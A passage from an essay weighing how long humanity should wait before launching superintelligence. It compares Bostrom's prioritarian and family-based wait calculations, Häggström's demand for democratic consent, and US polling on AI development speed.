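He considers whether the poor might be able to wait longer because they are younger on average. Life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years. The gap in remaining years among people now alive is much smaller, because poor countries have so many children, but it doesn't close. The poor therefore also have somewhat less time to wait. But this argument depends on access. If a cure takes 15 years to reach a village in Chad, people there will bear the full risk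 of an early launch and get much less of the benefit.

Many moral philosophers think that helping someone matters more the worse off they are, a view known as prioritarianism. It usually favours an earlier launch, because the people who would gain most from speed are often badly off. But it isn't obvious who is worse off when lives differ in length. Bostrom compares four ways of deciding:

| What makes someone badly off | Who gets priority | Effect on the launch date |
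|---|---|---|
| Having few years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| Having lived few years so far | The young | Later |
| Having a short life in total | In rich countries, people of around 80 more than the young | Earlier |
| Dying before about 70 | The young | Later |

A child in a rich country can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress, and so to live longer in total than someone who is 80 now. This explains the third row, which may be surprising because people of 80 have already lived a long time.

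Bostrom argues against counting years already lived with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who have the same genetic disease. Both will die at 30 without a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong to say that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived fewer years. Bostrom also rejects the view in the last row, that a life is full at about 70, which leaves the two measures that favour an earlier launch.

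Giving some people's interests more weight changes the best wait only modestly. For the grandmother, daughter and grandson in the opening table, the best wait is 12 years if all three count equally, 10 if the grandmother counts double, and 14 if the grandson counts double.

Judging who is worse off by people's prospects before the launch is also a problem, because their lives may turn out very differently. About two billion people now alive are under 15. If a launch kills everyone, those children will have had some of the shortest lives of anyone now alive, far shorter than those of most people who die during a delay. A prioritarian who judges by how lives actually turn out would give these deaths extra weight. That is a good reason to wait longer, and it could easily outweigh the priority Bostrom gives to the old.

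### Children and parents

People also care about their relatives. The same family gives a way to test Bostrom's view that concern for the young and concern for the old roughly cancel out:

| Person | Best wait if they think only of themselves | Best wait if each of the others matters half as much |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother, 70 | 6 or 7 years | 10 years |
| Daughter, 45 | 17 years | 13 years |
| Grandson, 20 | 25 to 30 years | 14 years |

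Adding up everyone's concerns supports him. If all three care about each other equally, each person's life gets the same extra weight, so the best wait for the family stays at 12 years. Parents may well love their children more than their children love them, but if everyone cared twice as much about younger relatives as about older ones, the wait would grow by less than a year. If nobody cared about older relatives at all, it would grow by about two years.

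But the individual changes don't cancel out. The grandson moves his preferred date forward by more than a decade, while the grandmother moves hers back by only three or four years. After 15 years, another year of waiting lowers the risk by about one percentage point, but the grandmother, who would then be 85, has about a 7% chance of dying in that year. The grandson therefore gives up little by going sooner, and she gains a lot. The daughter would have the deciding vote in the family, and her concern for the others makes her want the launch four years earlier. In this example, love for one's family mostly favours speed. It also reduces the disagreement between grandmother and grandson from about 20 years to four.

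This works only for relatives who are already alive. A woman who hopes for great-grandchildren has another reason to want humanity to survive, but descendants who haven't been born give her no reason to want faster AI development.

### Asking everyone first

Some critics think that asking people first matters just as much as doing what would be best for them. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to lift. The driver asks a passenger and two family members whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström observes that the driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman was about to release GPT-5 without asking the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

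That release killed nobody, and five minutes is a poor comparison for a cure for ageing. He gives a closer precedent. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead without anyone asking the rest of the world.

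Häggström also warns against approving risks one at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. If each new model carried a separate 2% risk, humanity's chance of survival would fall below half after 35 releases.

In medicine, consent means that each patient can refuse. That standard can't work for superintelligence, because one refusal among eight billion people would amount to a permanent ban. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In his reply to Bostrom, he sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population.

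Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that we impose risks of death on other people all the time. A commuter might run over a pedestrian, and someone with a cold might pass on a fatal infection. If these acts are permissible, imposing a risk can't be wrong in itself, and the argument has to be about the size of the risk. Decker is right about this, but a commuter differs from a company that launches a superintelligence in three ways. The commuter's risk to others is tiny, road users impose much the same risk on one another, and voters can change the speed limit.

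A better reply is that delay also kills people who never agreed to it, and nobody can opt out of either delay or a launch. A 40-year-old with motor neurone disease who would gladly accept a 20% risk of catastrophe cannot take that risk without imposing it on everyone else. The difference between killing and letting die gives some reason to ask for a stronger justification from those who want to launch. But a government that bans superintelligence does more than let people die, because it stops others from trying to save them.

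This weakens the idea that waiting needs no consent, but it doesn't defeat the demand for a vote. If launching and waiting both impose deaths on people who object, voting seems fairer than leaving the choice to a few executives. Requiring a two-thirds majority to launch would favour the young and healthy, while requiring one to delay would favour the old and sick. A simple majority has a weakness too, because it counts a healthy man who would slightly prefer to wait as much as a dying woman who needs the launch now.

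### What Americans tell pollsters

Judging by American opinion, Häggström's condition is far from being met. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,140 American adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans said it was too fast. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

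People respond similarly when asked about superintelligence itself. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that more than half of US voters oppose companies building it. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* describes an earlier survey in which 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so it has an interest in the result, but the independent polls found similar views.

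Fewer people, 30%, say superintelligence should never be developed, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered several options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems.

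Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. About two-thirds of voters backed the Sanders and Casar bill when the choice was to support or oppose it. But in a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no regulation. Many people will support a ban if the alternative seems to be doing nothing, but will choose milder measures if those are available.

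Young people might be expected to be the most cautious, since they can wait longest. Gallup (2026) finds that young adults' opinion of AI has fallen more than other Americans' this year, but its questions covered matters such as jobs and how businesses use AI, so the results are weak evidence of whether young adults are thinking of their chances of living to 1,000. Americans are also only about 4% of the people a launch would put at risk. Pollsters testing Häggström's condition would have to survey people in India and Nigeria too, and tell respondents what they might lose by waiting as well as by going ahead.
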